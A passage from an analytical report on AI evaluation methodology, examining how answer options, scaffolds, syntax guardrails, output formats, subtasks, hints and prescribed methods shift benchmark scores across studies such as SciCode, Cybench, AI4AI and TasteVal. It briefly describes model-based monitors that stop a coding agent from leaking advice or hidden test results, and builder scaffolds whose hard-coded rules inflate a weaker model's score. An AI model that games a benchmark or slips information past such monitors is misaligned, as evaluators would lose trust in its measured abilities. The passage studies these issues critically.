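These gaps reflect grading as well as format, because a program graded the multiple-choice answers and a language model graded the open ones. Three of the 50 MMLU questions also referred to their options, so they made little sense without them. Excluding those three questions reduced the multiple-choice advantage in direct calls from 8.8 to 6.0 points. The true effect of the options on MMLU is therefore probably smaller than 9.2 points, though the experiment cannot show by how much.

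An evaluator can also withhold the answer options until the model has responded. In *Cascaded Information Disclosure for Generalized Evaluation of Problem Solving Capabilities* (Yan, Sawada and Goyal, 2025), a model answered freely, and then a second call, which did not see the question, matched the answer to an option. With GPT-4o doing the matching on GPQA-Diamond, the score of the strongest of six models fell from 58.1% to 47.5%, and that of the weakest rose from 20.7% to 35.3%. The gap between the best and worst model shrank from 37.4 to 12.1 points.

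Yan and colleagues conclude that ordinary multiple choice exaggerates the differences between models. But GPT-4o, which matched the models' answers to the options, may have added some of its own ability to the weaker models' answers. When each model matched its own answers, the gap was 21.2 points, so a good part of the narrowing comes from the choice of matcher.

For some purposes, even short open questions are too restrictive. *Long-Form Tasks*, by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, explains why the UK AI Security Institute began asking for complete plans when it tested models as scientific assistants. Short questions measure what a model knows, but guiding a person through an experiment also takes planning and reasoning. Experts invent most short questions for the test, so it is unclear whether a real user would need the answers. The most direct test compares people who have the model with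 people who have only the internet, but such studies are slow and expensive.

In one of the institute's tasks, the model has to write instructions for making petunias resistant to a pesticide without letting the modified gene spread to other plants. A language model grades the result from 0 to 10 using a list of criteria written by experts, and 5 or more counts as feasible. The grader rated 86% of the plans by o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, as feasible. Human experts then checked a small sample of passing plans from all the models and downgraded more than 70% of them. One common problem was that plans did not name a specific DNA carrier (vector), which the criteria required.

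Pencharz and colleagues also warn that a valid method gets a low score if the experts did not think of it when they wrote the criteria. Even after the options are removed from a test, the criteria therefore still limit which answers can earn points, but the model cannot see these criteria or get help from them.

### Limiting what an agent can do

An evaluator can restrict an agent's actions as well as its answers. In the best-known early example, *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) built a scaffold for repairing software and called some of its features "guardrails". At the time, models with only a command line often failed. They rewrote whole files to change a few lines and got no message when an edit went wrong.

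SWE-agent gave the model a command that replaces a range of lines in a file. After each edit, a program checked the new code for errors such as a missing bracket. If the edit broke the syntax, the scaffold discarded it, showed the model the error and asked it to try again. If a search had more than 50 matches, the scaffold showed none of them and suggested a narrower search.

The syntax check aims to stop one error from leading to the next. In just over half of the runs with GPT-4 Turbo, at least one edit failed. The model had a 90.5% chance of eventually completing an edit when it first attempted it, but only a 57.2% chance after one failed attempt. Some of that drop must be because hard edits are more likely to fail both the first time and later.

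Yang and colleagues then changed one feature at a time and ran GPT-4 Turbo on 300 tasks:

| Version of SWE-agent | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Standard version | 18.0% |
| Edit command without the syntax check | 15.0% |
| No edit command | 10.3% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| Search that shows matches one at a time | 12.0% |
| File viewer that shows the whole file, not 100 lines | 12.7% |
| Full history, not only the last five outputs | 15.0% |

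The syntax check is the clearest guardrail in the table, but the evidence for it is weak. The 3-point difference is nine tasks out of 300, and chance would typically produce a difference of about that size if the two runs were independent samples. The evidence for the edit command is stronger, with a difference of 23 tasks, but removing the command also removed the syntax check.

An extra tool can lower a model's score. When the search tool displayed matches one at a time, the model tended to look at every match until it reached its spending limit or maximum input length, and it solved fewer tasks than it did with no search commands. The limit of 50 matches prevented this by forcing the model to search for something more specific.

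The researchers report that SWE-agent's solve rate was 10.7 percentage points higher than that of an agent with only a command line. But SWE-agent's prompt included a worked example, which the other agent's prompt lacked. With an example, the command-line agent solved 11.0% of tasks, which reduces SWE-agent's advantage to 7 points.

A rule against broken code can also block sensible edits. A programmer who has to change two places in a file may leave the code broken between the two edits, and SWE-agent's edit command did not allow that. The restriction probably did little harm, because the model could still edit files with ordinary Linux commands.

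Some later scaffolds restricted the model's actions more, and others less. *SWE-MILE* (2026) describes RepairAgent, which changes the available tools at each stage of a repair, and Agentless, which replaces the agent's free choice of actions with a fixed sequence of finding the fault, repairing it and checking the repair. mini-swe-agent gives the model only a command line, so the model can save a file with a syntax error and has to notice the error when it runs the program. GPT-4 Turbo did badly with a similar set-up in 2024, but the choice of scaffold made little difference to success for the newer models in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*.

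### The dispute over output formats

A grading program has to find the answer in the model's reply, so evaluators often ask for JSON, a text format with named fields such as "reasoning" and "answer". They can request the format in the prompt or enforce it with constrained decoding. A language model produces text one token at a time by assigning a probability to every possible next token. Constrained decoding sets the probability to zero for any token that would break the format and scales up the rest.

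*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported that such restrictions damage reasoning, and that stricter ones usually do more damage. When asked to join the last letters of four names, models did much worse in JSON mode, a setting that guarantees valid JSON, than in ordinary language. JSON mode helped on some classification tasks, which the researchers attribute to a narrower range of possible answers.

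Their own data suggest that part of the damage came from the order of the fields. In JSON mode, GPT-3.5 Turbo always wrote the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so it committed to an answer before doing any reasoning. A different order could have avoided this.

In November 2024, .txt, a company that sells software for structured output, published a reply, Kurt's *Say What You Mean*. Kurt found that the original study had used different prompts for the two formats. One of the JSON prompts included an instruction to use "the tool" but didn't explain what the tool was or mention JSON. With better prompts, Llama 3 8B scored slightly higher with enforced structure on all three reasoning tasks: 78% against 77%, 77% against 73%, and 44% against 41%. The company has an obvious interest in this result, and the differences are small. The 4-point difference on the last-letter task, which had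 150 questions, amounts to six answers.

Kurt also showed how much scores depend on the program that reads the replies. The same recorded replies to the last-letter task scored 35% with a strict search pattern, 57% when another language model extracted the answers and 61% with a more flexible pattern. The strict pattern had missed correct answers such as "e-S-S-E". A test without an enforced format can therefore underestimate a model because the grader fails to recognize correct answers.

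In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separately measured how requesting a format and enforcing it affect accuracy. They compared free answers with answers in four formats, first only requesting the format in the prompt and then also enforcing it. For six models with downloadable weights, 39 of 72 combinations of model, task and format showed a significant effect, and 36 of those 39 showed it when the format was only requested. Requesting the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6.

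Most of the newer commercial models in the study had no such problem. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano did slightly better on average when the prompt requested a format. But GPT-5.4 nano lost 59.4 points on mathematics when the software enforced XML, another format with labelled fields, compared with only 2.7 when the prompt requested it.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give a mathematical reason why enforcement need not do harm. Keep the prompt and the model's reasoning fixed, and let Y be the correct answer in the required format. At each token t on the way to Y, let Zₜ be the total probability that the model gives to permitted tokens. Then

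P(Y with enforcement) = P(Y without enforcement) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

Z is never greater than 1, so dividing by it cannot make the correct answer less likely. Suppose the answer is a single token, and the model gives 50% to the correct answer, 30% to wrong answers in the right format and 20% to text that breaks the format. Enforcing the format removes the last 20% and raises the chance of a correct answer to 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%.

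The result depends on three conditions. The permitted answers must include the correct one, or its probability drops to zero. The grader must also reject badly formatted answers, because the gain can disappear if it accepts them. Finally, the reasoning must stay the same, but it may change if the format applies to it too. Nguyen and colleagues forced models to begin with "Let's think step by step", which usually helped but lowered one model's accuracy on a mathematics competition by 6.6%.

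In experiments published in October 2026, enforcing the format in software matched or improved on free generation when the prompt and format were the same. On the last-letter task, six models gained between 2.8 and 5.8 points when they reasoned freely and a second call extracted the final answer, with only that answer constrained. Besides the format, the software enforced a length of four letters, so a model that had skipped a name could no longer submit three.

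Limiting the content of the answer in this way gave the most consistent gains, up to 17.4%. Such limits are useful in a product, but in a capability test they are guardrails, because the evaluator has given the software information about the correct answer.

How much a format lowers scores also depends on what it requires. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, used a long prompt that required separate JSON fields for the understanding of the problem, the known values, the approach, each step with a check, and the answer. On hard mathematics problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score barely changed, at 88.7% with JSON and 89.3% without, but Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 88.7% to 52.5%. Haiku scored 80.7% when the prompt required the same content in prose, so the length of the instructions explains only a small part of the loss.

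This seems to contradict the finding by Lee and colleagues that Haiku 4.5 does no worse with JSON. The two tests used different problems and required different amounts of writing. In Fan's test, the token limit cut off many of Haiku's replies, which caused much of its loss. But GPT-4o mini, an older model, lost 28 points even with a token limit four times as high and no incomplete replies.

Fan argues that formatting competes with reasoning, and that only models with spare capacity can do both. The problem with this explanation is that Sonnet and Haiku were equally accurate without JSON, so their ordinary scores didn't show which had spare capacity. Strong models can also lose a little accuracy. On problems from a mathematics competition, Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% with JSON, a difference of seven answers out of 133.

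The studies agree much more on the remedy of letting the model reason first and format the answer afterwards. In Fan's test, Haiku scored 82.0% this way, compared with 54.3% when it did both at once and 89.0% with no required format. Lee and colleagues also recovered most of the lost accuracy, either with a second call that only reformatted the answer or by letting the model reason before its visible reply.

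Agents face the same problem because many scaffolds require each action as a function call, a structured message with the name of a tool and its inputs. When Fan forced GPT-4o mini to submit its solutions this way, the model wrote no reasoning first, and its accuracy on the hard mathematics problems fell from 60% to 10%. When the call was optional, the model used it for only 8 of 100 problems and scored 57%.

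## Subtasks, hints and ready-made solutions

The list of vetted datasets in the tobacco-tax test shows a model which data exist, but gives it very little help with analysing them. An evaluator can go further and give away part of the solution. The table lists four kinds of this help, from weakest to strongest.

| Help | Example in the tobacco-tax test | What the model still has to do |
|---|---|---|
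| Background facts | A note that smoking was already falling in many countries before the tax rose | See what this means for the analysis, then do all of it |
| Ordered subtasks | Questions about the trend before the tax, the trend after it, and the trend in countries with no new tax | Answer each question |
| Correct earlier results | The true trend before the tax, whatever the model calculated | Finish the remaining steps |
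| Ready-made code | A program that compares the countries and returns an estimate | Report the number, or nothing at all |

The order is only rough. A background note that spells out the decisive formula gives away more than a list of vague subtasks.

### Background and earlier solutions in SciCode

*SciCode* (Tian, Gao and colleagues, 2024) collects 80 research coding problems from the natural sciences and mathematics, mainly from scripts that scientists wrote for their own work. The problems can come with any of the first three kinds of help. They are split into 338 subproblems, each of which asks for one Python function and describes its inputs and outputs. The evaluator can show or withhold a background text written by scientists. For steps that build on earlier ones, the evaluator can pass on either the model's own earlier code or the reference solution.

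The standard set-up withholds the background and passes the model's own code on to later subproblems. A main problem counts as solved only if every subproblem is correct. In 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best of ten models, solving 26.0% of the subproblems but only 3 of the 65 main problems in the test set (4.6%). With the background, it solved 35.4% of the subproblems and 8 main problems, while GPT-4o went from solving 1 main problem to 6.

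Even the standard set-up helps the model a lot, because the list of subproblems is a plan for the whole program. No SciCode score, including the one for main problems, measures whether a model could come up with that plan itself.

The effect of correct earlier results is harder to determine from the paper. Models generally did better on steps with more reference solutions before them, up to about nine. But only long problems have a tenth step, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the solutions from differences between the problems.

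By July 2026 the strongest models were all scoring around 60% on subproblems because the test itself was defective. Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *SciCode-Verified*, checked all 65 test problems and found 263 defects, 192 of which caused correct solutions to fail. Often the reference solution followed a convention, such as a choice of sign, that the prompt didn't mention. After the corrections, the scores of twelve models rose from 45–60% to 84–98% on subproblems and from 9–27% to 69–92% on main problems. Adding a missing convention also gives the model information about the expected answer, but it repairs the test because even a highly skilled model could not have deduced the convention.

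These scores include the background, and under the protocol that Hu and colleagues describe, each step may also call the reference functions for earlier steps. They ran five of the models again without the background:

| Model | Subproblems solved without background | Change from score with background | Main problems solved without background | Change from score with background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
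| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | −12.5 pp | 65.6% | −25.0 pp |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.5% | −16.7 pp | 51.6% | −35.9 pp |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.9% | −10.4 pp | 57.8% | −20.3 pp |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 68.1% | −22.1 pp | 46.4% | −31.7 pp |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 62.8% | −20.9 pp | 40.6% | −28.2 pp |

To find out what the background contributed, the researchers examined 31 subproblems that at least two of the top three models in the table solved only when given it. Some needed a specialist fact, such as a factor of two in a formula about scattered light, and others needed a long derivation. Without the background for a problem about particles held in place by light, the three models wrote equations that contradicted each other.

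In another case, all three models used the textbook version of a method even though the prompt specified an unusual one. They followed the prompt only when the background repeated the instruction. In yet another, they knew the right method but made slips, such as halving a half-step twice. Hu and colleagues describe the losses as knowledge gaps, which fits the first two cases better than the last two. In those last two, the background worked as a reminder or a check, and a model might have benefited as much from rechecking its own code.

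With background, scores on the corrected benchmark can barely rise further, since GPT-5.6 Sol already solves 98.3% of the subproblems. Without it, they can still rise somewhat. "SciCode score" can also mean different things. Berkeley Lab switches the background on to give small models a better chance, according to its *About SciCode*. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, shows the share of subproblems solved, as measured by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. That firm used to include SciCode in its Intelligence Index, a composite score for comparing models, but SciCode is not among the nine tests listed for version 5.0.1 in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

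### Hacking challenges with and without subtasks

Unlike SciCode, which always supplies the subtasks, *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) runs the same challenges with and without them, so it can measure how much they help. It uses 40 challenges from four hacking competitions. In each challenge, the player has to find a secret string, called the flag, on a practice system. The first human team to solve a challenge took between 2 minutes and almost 25 hours, depending on the challenge.

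In unguided mode, the agent gets a description and some files, and has up to 15 rounds to find the flag. In subtask mode, it gets a series of questions in a fixed order, with up to five rounds and one answer for each. The last question always asks for the flag, which makes the two modes comparable. Cybench reports three scores:

- **Unguided:** the share of challenges solved without subtasks.
- **Subtask-guided:** the share of challenges in which the model answers the last question correctly, after going through the others.
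- **Subtask:** the average share of questions answered correctly, including the last.

In one example with five questions, GPT-4o answered four correctly, including the flag, for a subtask score of 0.8 and a subtask-guided score of 1. It gave the wrong file for the second question, and the right file's name then appeared in the third. Subtasks like these show the model where to go next and reveal earlier answers.

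The first results, with one attempt per challenge, were:

| Model | Unguided | Subtask-guided | Subtask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 10.0% | 12.5% | 36.8% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.5% | 15.0% | 20.5% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7.5% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.5% | 5.0% | 11.7% |
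| Llama 3 70B | 5.0% | 7.5% | 8.2% |

o1-preview answered the largest share of questions, yet it found only four flags with the subtasks and four without. Anyone who took its 46.8% as a sign that it could do nearly half of such work would have been badly wrong.

A subtask score can be so much higher than the unguided score partly because early questions are often easy, and partly because a challenge needs every step to work. But there is also a difference in what the model has to do. Its chance of solving a challenge alone is roughly

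P(solves it alone) = P(finds a workable route) × P(completes the route once found)

Subtasks supply the route, so they test only the second factor, whether the model can complete it. A model that completes 90% of the routes it is given but finds only 30% of them alone would solve 27% of the challenges. It could answer every subtask of a challenge correctly and still fail that challenge unguided, because the subtasks didn't require it to find the route. A model can also solve a challenge by a different route and fail subtasks based on the evaluator's route.

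Knowing which steps to take was apparently not the main obstacle for the models of 2024. The eight models together found 31 of 320 flags without subtasks and 35 with them. Three models each solved one fewer challenge with subtasks, which could easily be chance. On the hardest challenge, the subtasks pointed to the right technique, but no model could carry it out. The comparison is imperfect because a challenge with five subtasks allows up to 25 rounds instead of 15, but the extra rounds should have favoured the runs with subtasks.

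Cybench still lists all three scores on its leaderboard, but they no longer matter much for the strongest models. In April 2026, Anthropic reported in the system card (the safety and capability report) for Claude Mythos Preview that the model had solved all 35 challenges tested in each of ten attempts, and that the benchmark was no longer informative enough about leading models. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) describes a wider move from staged challenges to realistic environments.

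The newer tests differ in how much guidance they give the model. CyberGym, which Anthropic considers more informative, provides a general description of a known weakness in real software and asks the model to reproduce it. Mythos Preview scored 0.83. Outside testers gave an early version of the model a goal in simulated networks and left it to work out the steps. It completed one network that would take an expert an estimated ten hours or more, but failed on another that simulated industrial equipment.

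### A scaffold that answers the questions itself

The strongest kind of help may leave the model with nothing to do. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had strong "builder" models write scaffolds for weaker "target" models, without changing the target models' weights. The questions came from four benchmarks on theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know, believe and want. A question may ask where someone expects to find an object that another person has moved.

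The builder received 195 questions with their answers, and a program for calling the target model. It could write any scaffold, try it on these questions and revise it. Most builders did this about five times. A person then ran the finished scaffold on all 3,900 questions, a set the builder had never seen in full.

Of the 72 runs, 57 had GPT-5.4-mini as the target. With a plain prompt, it averaged 48.8% across the four benchmarks. Every scaffold raised its score, to 76.3% on average and 91.2% in the best run. The larger GPT-5.4 scored 61.9% with a plain prompt, so the scaffolds improved the average more than switching to the larger model did.

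The 57 scaffolds used mostly ordinary techniques, and all of them enforced an answer format. In 54, code identified which benchmark a question came from and sent it to a procedure written for that benchmark (routing). Special rules for wording, such as "least likely" in place of "most likely", appeared in 45. A deterministic solver, ordinary code that works out the answer by fixed rules, for instance by tracking who saw an object move, appeared in 31. Only seven had a second call or a rule to check answers, and those runs scored 9.7 points lower on average. The checks did not necessarily cause the lower scores, since the builders that added them may have been weaker in other ways.

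GPT-5.4-mini made many errors that rules like these could correct. With the plain prompt, it scored 41.2% on MMToM-QA, a benchmark with two options per question, where guessing would score about 50%. A model that does this badly is probably misreading the questions or losing answers to formatting, and both problems are easy to fix. The best scaffold corrected 1,717 wrong answers and made 105 right ones wrong. Errors on questions that need harder reasoning were more difficult to correct. On questions about what one person thinks another person thinks, the eight best scaffolds averaged 99.9% at the simplest level but 70.0% at the deepest.

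The other target, Gemini 3.5 Flash, started at 76.1%, so it had fewer errors to correct. Five builders raised its score by an average of 11.0 points, compared with 26.2 points for GPT-5.4-mini with the same builders. Almost all of Gemini's gain came from one benchmark, BigToM, where it had scored only 49%. The scaffolds slightly lowered its scores on the two benchmarks where it was already best.

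Qian and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between a target's room for improvement on a benchmark and its gain with a scaffold. They conclude that scaffolds mainly recover ability that the target already has but does not use reliably. This is plausible for answers lost to formatting, but the correlation is weak evidence for it because both quantities are calculated from the starting score. Suppose the scaffold's code got 90% on every benchmark without ever calling the target. The gain would be 90% minus the starting score and the room for improvement would be 100% minus the starting score, so the two would correlate perfectly even though the scaffold had recovered none of the target's ability.

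In one run with Claude Opus 4.7 as the builder, code and rules answered almost all of the questions, and the score was 87.9%. Replacing the target model, GPT-5.4-mini, with any other model would have made no real difference. In the best run, code answered 86% of the questions. Across the runs with records of how questions were answered, scaffolds that left less to the target model tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.72).

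The final score mostly shows the builder's ability. GPT-5.4-mini was always the target, yet the average score ranged from 56.3% with Grok 0.1 as the builder to 87.5% with GPT-5.5. When Opus 4.7 used more reasoning effort to write the scaffold, the average rose from 71.1% to 85.6%. Qian and colleagues suggest using the set-up to test builders, and they argue that finding shortcuts in a benchmark is part of a builder's skill and not cheating. That seems right for a test of builders, but the same 91.2% would be misleading as a measurement of GPT-5.4-mini's theory of mind.

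The runs in which GPT-5.4-mini wrote its own scaffold are less clear-cut. It averaged 68.1%, 19 points more than with the plain prompt. No stronger model was involved, so this gain is the model's own work in a way the other gains are not, but the model needed 195 solved examples to achieve it.

### What a hint costs in bits

None of these tests states how much its help was worth. Wen, Ma and Liang (2026), in *Priced Guidance*, measure it in bits. In their test, a model called the generator has to arrive at the main idea of a research paper it has not seen. It asks itself multiple-choice questions, such as which field the paper belongs to, and gives each possible answer a probability. A second model, the guide, knows the paper and picks the right answer. If the generator had given that answer probability p, the hint costs

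−log₂ p bits

An answer with a probability of one half adds 1 bit to the total, K, and one with a probability of one eighth adds 3 bits. A hint that the generator had nearly guessed therefore adds little. When the generator submits its idea, another model judges whether it matches the paper's, and K increases if that model accepts the idea only some of the time.

The cost has a direct meaning. Without the guide, the generator could pick each answer at random according to its own probabilities. Its chance of picking the same answers as the guide is the product of those probabilities, and including the judge's acceptance rate makes this 2⁻ᴷ. Since other answers might also lead to the idea,

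P(finds the idea without guidance) ≥ 2⁻ᴷ

If K varies between guided runs, the average of 2⁻ᴷ takes its place.

The paper illustrates this with ResNet, a well-known design for neural networks, and invented probabilities. The generator gives computer vision a probability of 0.30 as the field, so the first hint counts as 1.74 bits. The three hints total 7.38 bits, so without them the generator would find the idea at least 0.6% of the time, or about once in 167 attempts.

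Real papers required far more bits. Across 87 deep-learning papers from May to September 2026, recovering the central object and how it works took a median of 69.9 bits for Claude Fable 5.1, 70.4 for Claude Opus 5, 71.6 for GPT-6 Astra and 102.4 for GLM 5.3. A result of 69.9 bits guarantees only about a 1 in 10²¹ chance of success, which is too small to measure by running the model repeatedly. Choosing at random among Fable, Opus and Astra for each attempt lowered the median to 55.8 bits.

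The method also shows which kind of help a model needed most. In Opus 5's successful runs, hints about the field and type of contribution took 15 bits on average, out of a total of 72, while hints about missing keywords took 44. Sometimes none of the generator's phrases was right, and the guide had to confirm the first two letters of the missing one. The guide could usually steer Opus to the right area with fairly few bits, but Opus's guesses often didn't include the key concept.

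The number of bits needed depends on the scaffold as well as the model. Every generator received a map of deep learning with 3,035 entries, written by GPT-5.6 Sol, and a set of strategies for asking questions. Choosing an entry from the map adds bits to the count, but the map itself adds none. The guarantee therefore applies to the model together with this scaffold. The same idea could take fewer bits with a better scaffold or guide, so a high count does not prove that the idea was out of reach.

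Language models also summarized the papers and judged the matches, and Wen and colleagues noticed that some accepted ideas were vague. A more basic limit is that the measure covers only one particular idea out of a vast number of possible ones. A model could be very unlikely to produce a given paper's idea and still produce good ideas of its own. It could also produce the right idea once in a great many attempts without being able to tell that it was the one worth pursuing.

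## Fixed datasets and prescribed methods in tests of AI research

Researchers need skill to choose a question, find data and pick a method. If an evaluator prescribes one of these, the test no longer measures that skill. For example, the list of ten datasets removed most of the searching from the tobacco-tax test. Evaluators can also do this on purpose, to isolate one skill while keeping everything else the same for every model.

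### Preset steps in data-to-paper

*Autonomous LLM-Driven Research* (Ifargan, Hafner and Kishony, 2024) describes data-to-paper, an early system that used guardrails at almost every point. It took OpenAI's models of the time through 17 preset steps, from exploring a supplied dataset to writing each section of a paper. Each step was a separate conversation that included only the earlier results the designers considered relevant. Software checked the output of each step, and in some steps another model call also reviewed it. The checks on analysis code looked for common programming and statistical errors.

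The researchers first let the models choose their own questions about two simple datasets, a health survey with 253,680 responses and a record of Twitter interactions between members of the US Congress. The system wrote five papers on each dataset, taking about an hour per paper. The researchers checked the ten papers by hand and found major errors in two. One drew conclusions that went beyond its data, and the other used a faulty analysis.

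The system could not handle a dataset on coronavirus infections among health workers without help. The data came in two files with uneven time intervals, and the models merged the files wrongly or combined the intervals in a way that distorted the data. With about 15 short comments from a person, the system produced a sound paper.

Ifargan and colleagues then supplied the research goals of two published studies and ran the system ten times on each. For a study of a policy change in neonatal intensive care, the system reproduced the analysis in all ten runs and interpreted it correctly in eight. The other study compared ways of predicting how deep to insert a child's breathing tube. With the original goal, 90% of the papers contained major errors, compared with 10% to 20% for nearly identical goals that involved fewer prediction models. The steps and the data were the same, so the breadth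 of the question alone changed the success rate by at least 70 percentage points. Even with the broad goal, the system produced correct papers when a person made a few comments, usually on the code.

When the models could choose their own questions about the data from these two studies, they usually picked ones similar to or simpler than the published questions. The resulting papers were correct but often less interesting. A test that lets a model choose its question therefore has to grade the question too, or the model can raise its score by asking something easy.

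These results do not show how much the 17 steps helped. The researchers varied the data, the goal and the amount of human help, but they did not compare the system with the same models working without preset steps.

### Five levels of guidance in Curation-Bench

In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the guidance they gave an agent and kept the task the same. Their benchmark, Curation-Bench, tests how well an agent selects training data. In the main version, the agent may select 10,000 examples from a pool of 665,000 to train a model to answer questions about images. Fixed software trains the model on the selection and averages its scores on eight benchmarks. The agent has ten rounds, sees the result of each, and is scored on its best. It cannot change the model, the training recipe or the evaluation.

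The model scored 28.8 before this training and 37.1 after training on the whole pool. Training on ten random selections of 10,000 examples gave an average score of 31.9 and a best score of 32.5. Two published selection methods, ICONS and ARDS, scored 33.3 and 33.2 with the same number of examples, so a published method and its rivals can differ by a few tenths of a point.

Kang and colleagues gave Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, five levels of guidance:

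- **Open prompt:** the task, the tools and a basic loop of inspecting data, selecting, training, evaluating and taking notes.
- **Optional strategies:** a short list of approaches, such as balancing the sources or removing duplicates.
- **Optional papers:** summaries of published methods that the agent could consult.
- **Required evidence:** before each change, the agent had to write down an observation based on concrete evidence, a hypothesis and the effect it expected.
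- **Required adaptation:** in each round, the agent had to choose a published method, explain why it applied and adapt it into working code.

A language model then labelled every round. A round was "shallow" if the agent made a small reactive change with a weak rationale, and "effective" if it improved the score.

| Guidance | Mean score and standard deviation | Lowest and highest session | Rounds with a new type of strategy | Shallow rounds | Effective rounds |
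|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open prompt | 33.7 ± 0.3 | 32.5 to 34.0 | 27% | 47% | 30% |
| Optional strategies | 33.8 ± 0.1 | 33.7 to 34.0 | 43% | 46% | 23% |
| Optional papers | 33.6 ± 0.1 | 33.4 to 33.7 | 38% | 37% | 27% |
| Required evidence | 32.9 ± 0.3 | 32.5 to 33.3 | 34% | 9% | 23% |
| Required adaptation | 34.0 ± 0.8 | 32.6 to 34.9 | 67% | 0% | 20% |

With the open prompt, the agent tended to find one workable approach and adjust it. In one session, it balanced the sources in the first round and scored 33.06. It then spent most of the remaining rounds shifting quotas between sources and finished with a best score of 33.74. The optional guides led it to mention more strategies, but it still mostly implemented low-effort ones such as quotas and length limits.

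The agent behaved very differently when it had to adapt published methods. In the best session, several adaptations failed before the agent tried selecting the examples on which the model made the largest errors. It then removed the examples with the very largest errors, which were probably bad data, and reached 34.9.

Some of the change in the labels follows from the rules, because an agent that must justify every change in writing will rarely have a weak rationale. The share of shallow rounds was therefore bound to fall. The labels also came from Opus 4.7, the same model that ran the agent. The rise in new types of strategy, from 27% to 67%, is better evidence because it concerns what the agent did. But the two strict versions also included structured logs and a rotation between categories of method, and the rotation alone could have produced much of the variety. Kang and colleagues acknowledge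 that their comparison cannot isolate one cause.

### How much the required method improved the score

The evidence for a better score is much weaker than the evidence for a change in behaviour. Required adaptation raised the mean by 0.3 points, while its sessions had a standard deviation of 0.8. If each condition had three sessions, as the open prompt did, the standard error of the difference is

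√(0.3²/3 + 0.8²/3) ≈ 0.5

With so few sessions, the 95% interval runs from roughly −1.4 to +2.0, so the true effect could be a large gain, a large loss or zero.

Even this calculation is uncertain, because the published figures for the open prompt are inconsistent. Three sessions with a lowest score of 32.5 and a highest of 34.0 can average at most 33.5, but the reported mean is 33.7. Either the range covers more than three sessions or one of the numbers is wrong.

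If we again assume three sessions, requiring evidence had the clearest effect in the table. It lowered the mean by 0.8 points, about three standard errors, even though the agent gave better reasons for its changes. This may be because the rule also required minimal changes, which kept the agent close to what it had already tried.

The paper's abstract highlights that the agent outperformed published methods with a tenth of their data. The best session did, scoring 34.9 against 34.5 for ICONS and 34.1 for ARDS, which both used 100,000 examples. The average session with required adaptation scored 34.0, below both methods. Each session's score also includes some luck, because it is the best of ten rounds measured on the same benchmarks that gave the agent its feedback. The best of ten random selections scored 0.6 points above their average.

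Required adaptation may still be useful to someone who can run many sessions and keep the best one, since it produced the highest score and a wide spread. Longer sessions might also help. When Kang and colleagues extended sessions to as many as 50 rounds, the average kept rising, and with required adaptation the spread between sessions narrowed.

In another experiment, the agent could rewrite examples with the help of a second model. The score after ten rounds was 32.8 when that model was Gemma3-4B and 34.1 when it was Qwen3.5-9B. This 1.3-point difference is larger than the 1.1-point difference between the best and worst guidance. A comparison of agents therefore has to give all of them the same tools, because otherwise the scores partly reflect differences between the tools.

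### A fixed programmer in TasteVal

Programming ability can distort a test of research judgement in the same way, because a bug can ruin the results of an excellent experiment. To prevent this, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) splits the work between two agents. The model under test is the Researcher, which decides what experiments to run and interprets the results. The Coder, which is always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. The Researcher never sees the code, and the Coder may not suggest experiments or draw conclusions.

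Two further model-based monitors enforce this division. One rejects experiment descriptions that dictate details of the code or leave research decisions to the Coder. The other checks the Coder's reports for advice and for results on the hidden test set. Without such rules, a capable Coder could fix a vague plan, and the Researcher would be credited for the Coder's work.

The benchmark has eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data or modelling human preferences. Each attempt may use up to 40 hours on one graphics processor (GPU). Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same Coder and the same budget, and used the best expert attempt on each task as the baseline. They measure efficiency with a compute multiplier:

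compute multiplier = GPU hours the expert needed / GPU hours the model needed

Both numbers refer to the same score, the worse of the expert's and the model's final scores. If the expert finishes after 40 hours with a score that the model passed after 20, the multiplier is 2. A model's result is an average over its runs and tasks, and for models far from the expert's level it also involves a comparison with other models.

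The best of the 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.30 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), while GPT-4, from 2023, had 0.03. The multiplier reflects how soon a model reaches a good result. Among leading models, it has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14.0 months before. But Opus 5.5's final scores were only 1.14 times as far above a simple starting solution as the expert's, and that measure has doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, without speeding up.

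TasteVal leaves out the choice of problem, and its tasks do not require original methods. None of the 540 model submissions sampled contained a structural component that was new to the literature, nor did the human experts' submissions.

The division of labour also requires a small extra skill, writing instructions that an AI programmer can follow without guessing. The monitor rejected 5.6 proposals per run from the experts behind the baseline but only 0.5 from Opus 5.5. Most of the experts' rejected proposals left too much unspecified. The experts' rejection rate fell by 69% between the first and last ten GPU hours, so they learned what the monitor would accept. Rejected proposals used no GPU time, which limits how much they weakened the baseline, but they took up some of the experts' working time.

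### Checks on the split and on older models

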